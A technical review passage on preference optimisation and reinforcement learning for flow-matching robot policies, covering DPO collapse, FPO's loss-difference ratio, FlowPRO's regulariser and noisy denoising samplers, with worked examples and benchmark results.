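A frozen copy of the policy generates both chunks in each preference pair from observations in recorded demonstrations, starting from the same noise. It generates the rejected chunk from the current observation and the preferred chunk from an observation one to four control steps later. The policy being trained receives only its normal input, without the later observation, and the loss scores both chunks under that input. This provides the shared context that DPO requires without anyone having to reset a robot.

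The labels depend only on which observation is later, not on human preferences or records of success. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred chunk won't be better in every pair. On real robots, they would have to execute both chunks to find out which is better.

They tested the method on GR00T N1.7, a VLA with a flow head, in a version of LIBERO with artificial delays. They froze the vision-language model and trained only the action head, adding the preference loss to the ordinary SFT loss. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four main suites.

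| Training | Mean | Delay of 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 74.20 | 92.25 | 84.90 | 69.25 | 50.40 |
| More SFT | 78.71 | 91.65 | 85.40 | 75.55 | 62.25 |
| SFT that also imitates the preferred chunks | 82.91 | 95.20 | 90.10 | 80.60 | 65.75 |
| DEFLECT | 85.76 | 93.60 | 91.05 | 85.30 | 73.10 |
| DEFLECT with random labels | 75.14 | 92.50 | 83.75 | 71.10 | 53.20 |
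| DEFLECT with reversed labels | 62.13 | 84.95 | 71.95 | 55.10 | 36.50 |

DEFLECT raised the mean by 11.56 points, but most of this gain didn't require a preference loss. More SFT gained 4.5 points, and imitating the preferred chunks gained another 4.2. The preference loss then added 2.85 points on average. Compared with imitation alone, it gained 7.35 points at the longest delay and did slightly worse at the shortest. The result at each delay comes from 2,000 attempts, so the gap at the longest delay is unlikely to be luck during testing.

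The runs with changed labels are better evidence for the surrogate itself. Reversing the labels lowered performance by 23.6 points, even though the chunks, the SFT loss and the amount of training stayed the same. The surrogate therefore gave training a usable direction, however inaccurate it may be as a likelihood.

The gain was much smaller for π0.5, which rose from 95.54% to 96.28%. That policy had already been trained to handle delays with an earlier method, VLASH. On real robots, DEFLECT succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at moving a cup on and off a conveyor, and VLASH in 26. On a harder version of the task, the counts were 27 and 25. Differences of two or three attempts could be luck. In a game of hitting targets that appear briefly, the robot hit an average of 13.6 per trial with DEFLECT and 10.4 with VLASH.

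### A loss difference in place of the PPO ratio

McAllister and colleagues use the same substitution for reinforcement learning. In flow policy optimization (FPO), a difference between old and new losses takes the place of PPO's probability ratio:

$$\hat\rho = \exp\big(L_{\mathrm{old}}(a) - L_\theta(a)\big).$$

The robot acts with the old policy, using any sampler and any number of steps. For each action, the software stores a few draws of noise and flow time, and the old policy's loss on them. During the update, it computes the new policy's loss on the same draws and uses the two losses to form the ratio for PPO's clipped objective. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with PolicyFlow, which keeps the exact density formula and estimates the divergence term in it with random probes.

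Suppose an update reduces the loss by 0.4 on one draw and increases it by 0.1 on another. The average reduction is 0.15, so the ratio is $e^{0.15} = 1.16$, within PPO's usual limit of 1.2. With only one draw, the ratio would be either 1.49 or 0.90. These average 1.20, which is higher than 1.16, and a ratio estimated from few draws is generally biased upward in this way. McAllister and colleagues argue that the gradient still points in the right direction. This is true at the first update, when every ratio is 1. Later, the error in the ratio can be correlated with the gradient, so the direction may be biased.

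The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood can cause problems when training on bad actions, but not on good ones. If an action has a positive advantage, training raises the surrogate ratio by making the action more likely or by narrowing the gap, and both are harmless. If the advantage is negative, training can lower the ratio by widening the gap, which makes the surrogate less accurate and leaves the bad action as likely as before. Later papers interpret the ratio differently. *ReFPO* (2026) justifies it as a ratio of ELBOs, while *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) treats it as a measure of policy change rather than the exact likelihood ratio.

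Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, found the original FPO fragile on harder robot tasks. They tried 27 combinations of settings on four simulated legged robots and couldn't make it stable. Their version, FPO++, computes and clips a separate ratio for every draw. In the example above, it would clip the draw with a ratio of 1.49 and keep the gradient from the other. For actions with a negative advantage, it replaces clipping with a penalty that pulls the ratio back towards 1.

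With both changes, the robots learned to walk reliably in simulation, and policies trained this way also ran on two real humanoids. Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned small image-based policies for manipulation, though neither these nor the walking policies were VLAs. In manipulation, FPO++ succeeded sooner than two methods that compute probabilities for the sampling steps. The original FPO also did well on the simpler manipulation tasks, perhaps because those policies had already learned from demonstrations. The special treatment of negative advantages made manipulation worse, so they turned it off for those tasks.

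### FPO on a VLA

To apply FPO to π0, Lyu and colleagues froze π0 and trained a second, smaller flow model, whose output π0 decodes into robot actions. The surrogate ratio therefore measures changes in the second model, not in π0's own flow head.

Lyu and colleagues also compute the ratio differently from McAllister and colleagues. Before taking the exponential, they subtract the batch mean from each loss reduction and divide by the batch standard deviation. Loss reductions of 0.001 and 0.003 then produce the same two ratios as reductions of 0.1 and 0.3. Clipping can still stop a few samples from dominating a batch, but it no longer limits how far the policy moves in absolute terms. They also write that they stop gradients through the ratio. With the loss as printed, this would leave the policy without a gradient, so their code presumably does something else.

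The trained system averaged 87.2% on LIBERO, with 65.3% on the Long suite. The results table includes the FAST version of π0, at 85.5%, but not the flow version that training started from, so the gain from reinforcement learning is unclear. The evidence is more direct on a simulated task in which two arms pass a cube between them. Success on that task rose from about 40% to 65%.

On one task, putting butter in a tray, the full method reached 78.5%. It reached 45.1% without clipping, and 32.4% when the surrogate ratio was replaced with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The soft actor-critic comparison changes the whole update rule, so it shows that this way of using the ratio worked better than the alternative, but not whether the ratio was accurate.

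### When the loss equals a likelihood

*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (Han, Sun and Lin, 2026) derives an exact formula for what the surrogate leaves out. The formula uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-density and points in the direction where noisy samples become more common. For a given action $a$, let $\Delta v$ be the velocity the model predicts minus the velocity that leads to $a$. Let $\Delta s$ be the model's score minus the score for noisy versions of $a$ alone. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $\Delta v \cdot \Delta s$ over noise, integrated over flow time, up to a small correction near the clean action and a constant that is the same for all models.

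The flow loss contains $\Delta v \cdot \Delta v$ instead. Separating it out, with a weight $w(\tau)$ for each flow time, gives

$$-\log p_\theta(a) = H_\varepsilon + \underbrace{\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} w(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}\|\Delta v\|^2\, d\tau}_{\text{weighted flow loss}} + \underbrace{\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta v \cdot (\Delta s - w(\tau)\Delta v)\big]\, d\tau}_{G} + B_\varepsilon.$$

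The entropy $H_\varepsilon$ depends only on the number of dimensions and on $\varepsilon$, the small distance from the clean action at which the calculation stops. The boundary term $B_\varepsilon$ corrects for stopping there and goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The remaining term, $G$, is zero if the score error is always $w$ times the velocity error.

If a model has learned a fixed set of demonstrations perfectly, the weight $w(\tau) = \tau/(1-\tau)$ makes $G$ exactly zero, so the weighted loss equals the negative log-likelihood apart from the constant and the boundary term. The ordinary flow loss, with $w = 1$, doesn't have this property even after perfect training.

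In the one-dimensional example, the exact log-density of a movement of 0.5 exceeds that of 0.7 by 2.00. The weighted loss also gives a difference of 2.00, but the ordinary loss gives only 0.31. A larger $\beta$ could compensate if all dimensions had the same spread, but the right correction depends on the spread, because the ordinary loss gives too little weight to errors most where demonstrations are most precise. A miss of one standard deviation always lowers the log-density by 0.5. The ordinary loss rises by 0.079 for such a miss when the standard deviation is 0.1, and by 0.016 when it is 0.02. On a robot, the ordinary loss would therefore tend to give too little weight to misses in the movements that need the most care, such as lining up a pin with a hole.

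Han and colleagues tested the weight on distributions with known densities. When they trained on fixed data, the weight reduced the average log-likelihood error from 0.80 to 0.22 in one dimension and from 19.4 to 3.0 in 32 dimensions.

During training, neither weight guarantees a correct value. The paper shows why with a two-dimensional example in which a flow produces a round cloud of points centred on zero. Adding a swirl rotates the points as they move but leaves the final cloud unchanged, so every action keeps its probability. But the swirl changes the velocities, so the flow loss at the centre goes up. With a swirl of strength 1, the surrogate ratio at the centre is about 0.72, although the true ratio is 1.

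A negative advantage at the centre would reward this swirl. Han and colleagues prove that when the penalty on the swirl is mild, the surrogate objective's best solution still contains some of it. Training then lowers the surrogate probability of a bad action without making the action rarer. DPO's loss on a rejected action could have the same problem, since it also rewards a higher flow error.

### How a wrong ratio can still help

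The reinforcement-learning experiments show that a model can earn a high reward even when its surrogate ratio is very inaccurate. A model trained with this ratio on a mixture of normal distributions in 32 dimensions reached a reward of 0.910 after 1,000 rounds, close to the results of about 0.99 in 4 to 16 dimensions. Yet the average error in its log-ratio was 1,383. An error of that size on a single sample makes the ratio wrong by a factor of about $10^{600}$.

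This figure probably overstates the error in each update. The paper describes it as relative to the source, so it appears to compare the final model with the one at the start of training, while the updates in successful runs compared the model with a more recent copy. The missing terms were also hard to estimate. In some runs the estimates grew to around a billion, which Han and colleagues treat as a failure of the estimator. Those runs had 32 dimensions, and a robot's action chunk can have 1,000.

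The update can succeed with such a poor ratio for several reasons. The new and old models are identical at the start of every round, so the surrogate ratio is exactly 1. The first step then lowers the flow loss on actions with positive advantages and raises it on the others. For actions with positive advantages, this is imitation with more weight on better outcomes, which makes sense even if the loss is not a likelihood.

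Later in the round, the error in the ratio changes the objective. Without clipping, training maximizes each reward multiplied by $e^\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error in the log-ratio. If every action has the same error, their ranking doesn't change, but unequal errors can change it. For example, if two actions have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and errors of 0 and 0.2, their adjusted rewards are 1.0 and 1.10, so training favours the worse action. Clipping limits this distortion by capping the weight of a sample, which may be why removing it hurt Lyu and colleagues' policy so much. In Han and colleagues' tests, though, some runs without clipping succeeded, and tighter limits weren't always better.

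How often training updated the old model mattered more. In one and two dimensions, replacing it with the current model every round worked best. In higher dimensions, the best results came from using a moving average of recent models and penalizing drift from the starting model. No tested configuration reached a reward of 0.90 when the old model stayed fixed at the starting point.

A more accurate likelihood formula didn't help either. The weight $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which makes the loss exact after perfect imitation, reduced the 32-dimensional reward from 0.910 to 0.209. Flow-DPO also produced worse videos with the weighting from its derivation. A loss that agrees better with theory at one point in training therefore isn't necessarily a better training signal.

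These results are less reassuring for DPO than for FPO. Like PPO on action tokens, FPO keeps collecting new attempts, which can correct its mistakes. DPO usually keeps the reference model and the pairs fixed, so the errors can grow as the policy moves away from the reference. DEFLECT also keeps them fixed, but its SFT loss keeps pulling the policy towards the demonstrations. Without that loss, its average success on Kinetix, a benchmark of fast simulated tasks, fell from 89.2% to 15.1%.

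## Why plain DPO can ruin a flow policy, and how it has been stabilized

When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, trained a flow VLA with plain DPO to pack cosmetics, it succeeded in only 13% of attempts. The preferred actions kept a higher implicit reward than the rejected ones throughout training, which is all that a low DPO loss requires. But both rewards fell far below zero, so the policy had moved away from the good actions as well as the bad ones.

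### A correct ranking of two abandoned actions

If the preferred action has an implicit reward of −100 and the rejected one has −110, the margin is 10 and the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.000045. Rewards of 5 and −5 would give the same loss. But if the rewards are exact log-ratios with $\beta = 1$, a reward of −100 means the preferred action is only about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Further training on this pair won't correct this, because the pair's weight in the gradient is also only about 0.000045.

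Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They argue that the likelihoods of both outputs tend to fall because supervised training has already made them much higher than those of nonsense outputs. Later updates can erode that advantage, and the DPO loss does not push the model to restore it once the gap between the two outputs' likelihoods is wide enough.

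### Where the probability goes in text

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

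The effect can also make a model less safe. Training meant to make Llama 3 refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Razin and colleagues trace this to preference pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop more effectively than adding a supervised term to the loss.

Other researchers have found the same pattern in larger datasets. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both likelihoods fall on test prompts as well as training prompts. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) finds severe drops in the likelihood of many preferred summaries after one pass through the data. However, the preferred reward can fall and still be positive, which means that the preferred answer is still more likely than it was under the reference model. In *ACPO* (2026),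 which studies vision-language models, DPO's preferred reward rose, then declined to about 2, while the rejected reward reached −25.

### Why a flow head can end up far from both actions

A language model that stops producing either answer in a preference pair must still choose tokens from its vocabulary, and a policy with binned actions can only choose movements within the range of its bins. A flow head has no such limit, so DPO can push its movements beyond any fixed range.

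Suppose the training data has been scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the preferred movement is 0 and the rejected one is 0.49. At flow time zero, the head's input is pure noise, so it is the same for both actions. The head therefore predicts one velocity, which points to some movement $u$. Its squared errors are $u^2$ on the preferred action and $(u-0.49)^2$ on the rejected one. If the reference head points midway between them, its two errors are equal and cancel. With rewards equal to the reductions in squared error, the DPO margin is

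$$(u-0.49)^2 - u^2 = 0.24 - 0.98u.$$

This margin grows without limit as $u$ becomes more negative.

| Movement the head points to | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.245 (start of training) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0 (preferred movement) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.26 |
| −10 | 100 | 110 | 0.000044 |

The loss is much lower at −10, far outside the normal range, than at the preferred movement. The last row corresponds to the rewards of about −100 and −110 in the earlier example.

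Replacing the flow loss with an exact likelihood wouldn't necessarily help. The log-density of a normal distribution with a fixed spread also depends on squared distance, so DPO would push its mean outwards in the same way. Pairs of similar movements are also risky. If the two movements were only 0.05 apart, the head would have to point to about −100 to reach the same margin, although training would move it there more slowly.

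At later flow times, the noisy versions of the two actions differ, so the network can raise its error on the rejected action without raising it on the preferred one. The squared error still has no upper limit, and large errors on one set of noisy inputs can spoil other movements because the same weights generate them all.

### Pairs from a rollback

FlowPRO changes both the data and the loss. An operator watches the robot and stops it when something goes wrong. The robot then moves back to a point just before the mistake, and a headset shows the operator the camera image from that moment so they can restore the scene. The operator demonstrates what the robot should have done from there. The demonstration becomes the preferred trajectory, and what the robot originally did from that point becomes the rejected one.

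Both trajectories therefore start from nearly the same state, as DPO requires. The operator also chooses how far to go back, so the rejected part can match the actual mistake better than it would under a fixed rule, such as APO's last ten actions. However, someone must reset the scene by hand for every pair.

The trajectories diverge after the starting point, so later states have only one of the two actions. For a state on the failed trajectory, Wu and colleagues construct the missing good action chunk. They find the closest point on the corrected trajectory by position, rotation and gripper opening, and use the next 50 actions from there as a target. The first 35 actions of the new chunk follow a smooth curve towards the target, and the last 15 copy it. The rejected chunk contains the actions the robot actually took over the same second.

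States on the corrected trajectory have no known bad action, so the same action chunk is used as both the preferred and the rejected example. The two rewards are then equal, and the gradients of the DPO term cancel exactly. Ordinary demonstrations are treated the same way, so one loss can handle all the data.

Wu and colleagues do not test the constructed chunks on a robot, but they argue that the curves are safe because they usually span no more than about a centimetre. They also exclude starting points from the last second of each failure, when the robot may be touching an obstacle. They report no failures caused by the interpolation.

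### Anchoring both rewards

The loss builds on work by Guo and colleagues, who show that DPO's loss over all possible answers splits into two parts. The first raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often people prefer it. The second ignores the labels and keeps the policy near the reference. Ordinary DPO computes the second part only on the labelled pairs, so it no longer controls the overall level of the answers' probabilities. Guo and colleagues restore that control by grouping all other answers into one "hyper response" and treating its comparison with each labelled answer as a tie.

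In a continuous space, any two exact actions together have zero probability, so the group of all other actions has probability one under both policies. Its reward is then zero, and Wu and colleagues can leave it out. With $e_\theta(a)$ now standing for the flow error averaged over noise and flow time, the reward of an action is

$$r(a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big[e_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) - e_\theta(a)\big],$$

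and the regularized preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(a_w) - r(a_l)\big) - \sum_{a \in \{a_w, a_l\}} \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(r(a)) + \log \sigma(-r(a))\big].$$

The first term is the DPO loss, and the sum is the proximal regularizer, which is smallest when both rewards are zero. The regularizer adds about half the absolute value of each large reward, whether positive or negative. With rewards of −100 and −110, the DPO loss alone is almost zero, but the regularizer adds about 50 and 55, bringing the total loss to about 105. At the start of training, when both rewards are zero, the total loss is 2.08.

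The regularizer also stops training from separating the two actions indefinitely. If training could set the two rewards freely, this loss would be lowest at 0.76 for the preferred action and −0.76 for the rejected one. In the one-dimensional example, where both rewards depend on the same prediction, the loss is lowest at a movement of about −0.4, which still overshoots the preferred movement, but by far less than −10 does.

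FlowPRO then adds the ordinary flow training loss on the preferred action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{3}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} + e_\theta(a_w).$$

In the example, this brings the best movement to −0.06, close to the preferred one. DPO with the supervised term but no regularizer would do almost as well, at −0.07. The regularizer matters more where the network can change the two errors separately, because the supervised term doesn't limit the error on the rejected action. Neither term directly controls actions outside the data.

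### What each term did on the packing task

Wu and colleagues compared the parts of the loss on one task, in which a two-armed robot puts two cosmetic containers into a holder. They started from a policy trained on 773 demonstrations, collected 40 pairs of trajectories, and trained for one round. The unfamiliar starts put the containers in areas the demonstrations never covered.

| Training loss | Familiar starts | Unfamiliar starts |
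|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO with supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term alone | 90% | 75% |
| Regularized DPO without supervised term | 88% | 81% |
| Full method | 94% | 91% |

Both the supervised term and the regularizer prevent the collapse. When only the supervised term was added to DPO, the preferred reward stayed high but the rejected reward kept falling, and the policy did slightly worse than with supervised training alone.

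The full method's advantage is clearest at unfamiliar starts, where it beat supervised training by 16 points, or about three standard errors with 100 attempts per result. The 4-point lead at familiar starts could be luck. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning from bad actions, but they didn't test the supervised term and the regularizer together without the DPO term. Some of the gain could therefore come from staying close to the reference policy.

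Plain DPO might also do less harm with gentler settings. Training ran for 25,000 steps with batches of 20, drawing about 400,000 samples from just 40 pairs of trajectories. The DPO term was also strong, with 0.29 times the supervised term's effect on each action's flow error at the first update. For DEFLECT, this ratio was 0.05 on LIBERO and 0.01 on Kinetix, and there DPO with a supervised term did better than supervised training alone, without any regularizer.

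Zhu and colleagues started from a flow policy with 86.8% success, and it collapsed on Kinetix when they trained it without DEFLECT's supervised term. This confirms that plain DPO can destroy a working flow policy. They used a small simulated policy and a different kind of preference pair from FlowPRO's, so the problem isn't peculiar to FlowPRO's robot or data.

### Four tasks against other methods

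The main comparison adds three tasks: putting a cap on a pen in mid-air, plugging in a USB lamp, and opening, filling and closing a pencil case. Wu and colleagues trained each method for three rounds, using the latest policy as the reference each time. The table gives success rates in percent. The number before the slash is for training that started from π0, and the number after it is for training that started from π0.5.

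| Method | Packing | Pen cap | USB | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | 88 / 86 | 83 / 86 | 80 / 82 | 83 / 85 |
| Imitation with FlowPRO's batch mix | 90 / 93 | 89 / 92 | 85 / 89 | 89 / 87 |
| TPO | 92 / 95 | 94 / 93 | 87 / 91 | 88 / 90 |
| Advantage conditioning | 94 / 92 | 91 / 94 | 90 / 93 | 90 / 88 |
| FlowPRO | 99 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 92 / 95 | 93 / 93 |

FlowPRO did best in all eight comparisons and finished the tasks fastest. It averaged 96.0%, compared with 91.3% for TPO and 91.5% for advantage conditioning, which gives the policy an extra input labelling behaviour as good or bad. Part of its lead over simple imitation comes from the makeup of the training batches, since giving the newest corrections a larger share of each batch raised imitation from 84.1% to 89.3% without using a preference loss.

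Each figure averages three training runs. The main text lists 100 test attempts per run, but 100 is the total for all three runs in the statistical appendix. The runs typically differ by about two points, which fits 100 attempts per run better, since results from fewer attempts would vary more. Even with the lower count, FlowPRO's consistent lead across eight comparisons is hard to explain by luck.

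A bigger concern is that Wu and colleagues implemented all the competing methods themselves. Their version of TPO puts the sum of a trajectory's rewards into FlowPRO's regularized loss, unlike the original, so the regularizer limits the whole sum. For a trajectory with 100 states, the preference terms alone would balance when each state's reward had changed by less than 0.01 on average. This version may therefore learn less from failures than a well-tuned TPO would. Their version of advantage conditioning also replaces the original method's learned value function with labels from the rollback pairs. The results show that FlowPRO works well on this robot, but they are weaker evidence that it beats the best version of each alternative.

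### Stabilizers from image generation

DPO causes the same problem in image generators, where researchers have proposed other remedies. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes models that keep lowering the DPO loss by raising their error on rejected images, which has no upper bound, until their internal representations collapse. Its remedy adds the ordinary training loss on both the preferred and the rejected image. If this loss has a small weight, DPO can still favour the preferred image, but the growing squared error eventually outweighs any benefit from moving further away from the rejected one.

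Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, instead weaken the push away from the rejected image whenever it would increase the error on the preferred one. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output, they multiply the rejected gradient by

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l},$$

where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. In the one-dimensional example, this lets the head move from the midpoint to the preferred movement and then stops it from overshooting. The protection is only approximate in a real network, because the formula ignores how the weights connect the two outputs.

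FlowCPO, by Han and colleagues, turns the push away from rejected outputs into a second imitation task. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the model and trains one blend of the model and the copy to match the preferred image. It also trains a mirrored blend, which moves the opposite way when the model changes, to match the rejected image. The loss is a sum of squared errors, so it can't fall below zero.

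Han and colleagues acknowledge that this floor doesn't guarantee stable training. In their formula, the gradient points in the same direction as in a simplified Flow-DPO loss when the model and its copy are identical and both images have equal weight. The best movement in the one-dimensional example can therefore shift further outwards each time the copy catches up.

In tests on an image generator, FlowCPO scored 0.84 for including the requested objects and 0.87 for rendering text, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for Flow-DPO. The results were mixed when the preference images came from other models. A separate test of simple repulsion, which pushes the model away from rejected images, suggests that the strength of the push matters. Training on preferred images alone gave an object score of 0.72. Adding repulsion with a weight of 0.1 raised the score to 0.77. A weight of 1 lowered it to 0.70 and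 worsened the images on other measures, and training diverged at a weight of 10. FlowCPO's own version of repulsion also diverged at a weight of 10.

None of these three papers tests its method on a robot. The supervised term and FlowPRO's regularizer have been tried on real robot arms, but the direct comparison between them comes from the single packing task.

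## Treating denoising steps as actions in reinforcement learning

A flow head's usual sampler is random only in its starting noise, so PPO has no later choices to reinforce. Adding fresh noise at every denoising step makes each step a draw from a normal distribution with a known density. PPO or GRPO can then raise or lower that density much as it does the probability of an action token. The ratio of these densities is exact, unlike a ratio built from loss differences, but it describes the whole series of steps rather than only the robot's resulting movement.

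### From a fixed step to a random one

Let $a_0$ be the starting noise, $a_K$ the finished action chunk and $\delta = 1/K$ the step size. The ordinary sampler moves from $a_k$ to exactly one next point. The noisy sampler uses that point as the centre of a normal distribution and draws from it:

$$a_{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k,\, \sigma_k^2 I), \qquad \mu_k = a_k + \delta\, v_\theta(a_k, \tau_k, o).$$

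The series $a_0, \dots, a_K$ is the denoising path. Its density is the product of the step densities, so its log-density is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_0, \dots, a_K \mid o) = \log \mathcal{N}(a_0; 0, I) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \mathcal{N}(a_{k+1};\, \mu_k,\, \sigma_k^2 I).$$

The first term is the same for the old and new policies, so it cancels from PPO's ratio. While the robot acts, the software stores every point on the denoising path. Once the rewards are known, PPO makes the steps more likely if the chunk did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. This takes only ordinary passes through the network, with no divergence to compute.

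The ratio is more sensitive to policy updates when there is less noise. If an update moves the centre of a step by 0.01 in one dimension, the log-ratio typically changes by about 0.1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but by about 1 when it is 0.01. With too little noise, even small updates therefore trigger clipping, but adding too much makes the robot's movements clumsy.

### Two paths to the same movement

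Suppose a two-step sampler starts from noise of 0 and moves by an average of 0.25 in each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An update changes the average moves to 0.35 and 0.15. The path densities change, even though the finished movements have the same distribution as before, centred on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

| | Old density | New density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 0 → 0.25 → 0.50 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 0.37 |
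| Path 0 → 0.35 → 0.50 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 2.72 |
| Movement of 0.50 by any path | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

Under the old policy, both steps of the first path land exactly on their centres, so each has a density of 3.99 and their product is 15.9. In the second path, both steps land one standard deviation from their centres, which reduces the product to 5.9. The software would have to integrate over every possible middle point to get the density of the movement itself.

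Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this difference in *ReinFlow* and prove that the path density still gives the right policy gradient. The reward depends only on the last point, so training can treat the whole path as one long action. In the example, the path ratios average exactly 1 over all the old policy's paths that end at 0.50. PPO's update is therefore correct on average before clipping, but noisier than one based on the movement's own density.

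DPO lacks this protection because it applies a logistic function to individual log-ratios. Its loss can fall because the policy reaches a movement by a different denoising path, even if the probability of the movement is unchanged. The same problem occurs when several token strings decode to one action.

### DPPO and ReinFlow

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained image generators by treating denoising steps as a series of decisions. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to robot policies with diffusion heads, in a method called DPPO.

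DPPO needed several adjustments to work well. Its value function receives the state of the environment but not the partly denoised action, and training gives less weight to the early, noisier denoising steps. Often it trains only the last few steps. DPPO computes each step's probability density with a standard deviation of at least 0.1, even when the sampler uses less noise. This keeps the probability ratios from becoming extreme but makes them inexact.

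On a simulated task in which two arms pass an object between them, DPPO exceeded 90% success when it received the simulator's state. With camera images it exceeded 50%, while a Gaussian policy trained with PPO stayed at 0%. Ren and colleagues also trained policies in simulation to attach a table leg, then tested them on a real robot. DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. The Gaussian policy had reached 88% in simulation, but on the real robot it moved jitterily and failed every attempt. Ren and colleagues, who tested small policies rather than VLAs, suggest that denoising keeps exploration close to the demonstrated movements because each step pulls the noisy action back towards them.

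ReinFlow extends the approach to flow policies, whose sampling is deterministic after the initial noise. It adds noise at each step and trains a small network alongside the policy to set the amount. The deployed policy doesn't use this network, so its sampling is deterministic again. In simulation, ReinFlow worked with a single denoising step on two manipulation tasks and with four steps on a two-armed task. The amount of noise mattered more than any other setting. A simulated walking robot barely improved when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, but more noise roughly tripled its original reward.

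### Flow-Noise and Flow-SDE

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *πRL*, brought these methods to VLAs with two variants. Flow-Noise follows ReinFlow. A learned network $\sigma_\phi$ sets the noise for each dimension, and PPO uses one ratio for the complete path:

$$\log \pi(a_0, \dots, a_K \mid o) = \log \mathcal{N}(a_0; 0, I) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \log \mathcal{N}\big(a_{k+1};\; a_k + \delta v_k,\; \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_\phi^2(a_k, o))\big),$$

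where $v_k$ is the predicted velocity at step $k$.

Simply adding noise widens the distribution of finished actions. Flow-SDE tries to prevent this by also changing the centre of each step. It uses a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion with random disturbances. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, had used the same conversion to train image generators with GRPO. In the notation used here, a step starts at $a_\tau$ and draws

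$$a_{\tau+\delta} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\tau,\; g^2 \delta I\big), \qquad \mu_\tau = a_\tau + \delta\left[v - \frac{g^2}{2(1-\tau)}\,(a_\tau - \tau v)\right].$$

The expression $a_\tau - \tau v$ is the head's estimate of the original noise still in the mixture. The correction removes some of that noise to make room for the fresh noise. For a chunk of $D$ numbers, the log-density of one step is

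$$\log p(a_{\tau+\delta} \mid a_\tau, o) = -\frac{\|a_{\tau+\delta} - \mu_\tau\|^2}{2g^2\delta} - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi g^2 \delta).$$

The last term cancels from PPO's ratio because training doesn't change $g$. The strength of the noise follows $g = c\sqrt{(1-\tau)/\tau}$, where $c$ is the noise level that developers choose. This formula is infinite at $\tau = 0$, so software needs a finite value for the first step. (*πRL* prints the equations for time running from action to noise, which contradicts its own definition of flow time. *Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation Models* (2026) gives the centre and variance in the direction used here.)

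In an earlier example, a demonstrated movement of 0.5 and noise of −1.1 gave a mixture of −0.7 at $\tau = 0.25$ and a velocity of 1.6. An ordinary step of size 0.25 leads to −0.30. With a noise level of 0.5, Flow-SDE instead samples the next value from a normal distribution with mean −0.16 and standard deviation 0.43.

*Precise* (2026) points out that the correction preserves the distribution exactly only with infinitely many steps and a perfect network. If every demonstrated movement were 0.5, the mixture at $\tau = 0.5$ should have a standard deviation of 0.50, but after the step above it has 0.57. With a step of 0.1, the error is much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.66 instead of 0.65 at $\tau = 0.35$. *Precise* derives a step rule that follows the SDE more closely when there are few steps. Chen and colleagues tried another correction, Flow-CPS, which reduced the error but did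 little to improve reinforcement learning.

### Two nested time scales

Flow-SDE treats denoising as an inner loop within the robot's task. In the outer loop, the robot observes the scene, executes a chunk and receives any reward. In the inner loop, the observation stays fixed while the head turns noise into that chunk. Each denoising step depends on the observation and the partly denoised chunk, and the reward is zero until the robot executes the chunk.

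Treating each denoising step as an action makes the task much longer for the learning algorithm. On LIBERO-Long, Chen and colleagues allow 480 robot actions per attempt and execute ten from each chunk, so an attempt has up to 48 chunks. With four denoising steps per chunk, that makes up to 192 decisions. Flow-SDE adds noise at only one randomly chosen denoising step per chunk and runs the others deterministically, which leaves PPO at most 48 decisions to score. This halved the computing time on LIBERO-Goal without lowering final success.

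In the same comparison, Flow-Noise learned in fewer updates but took about as long as Flow-SDE with noise at every step, because it has to recompute the entire path to get its density.

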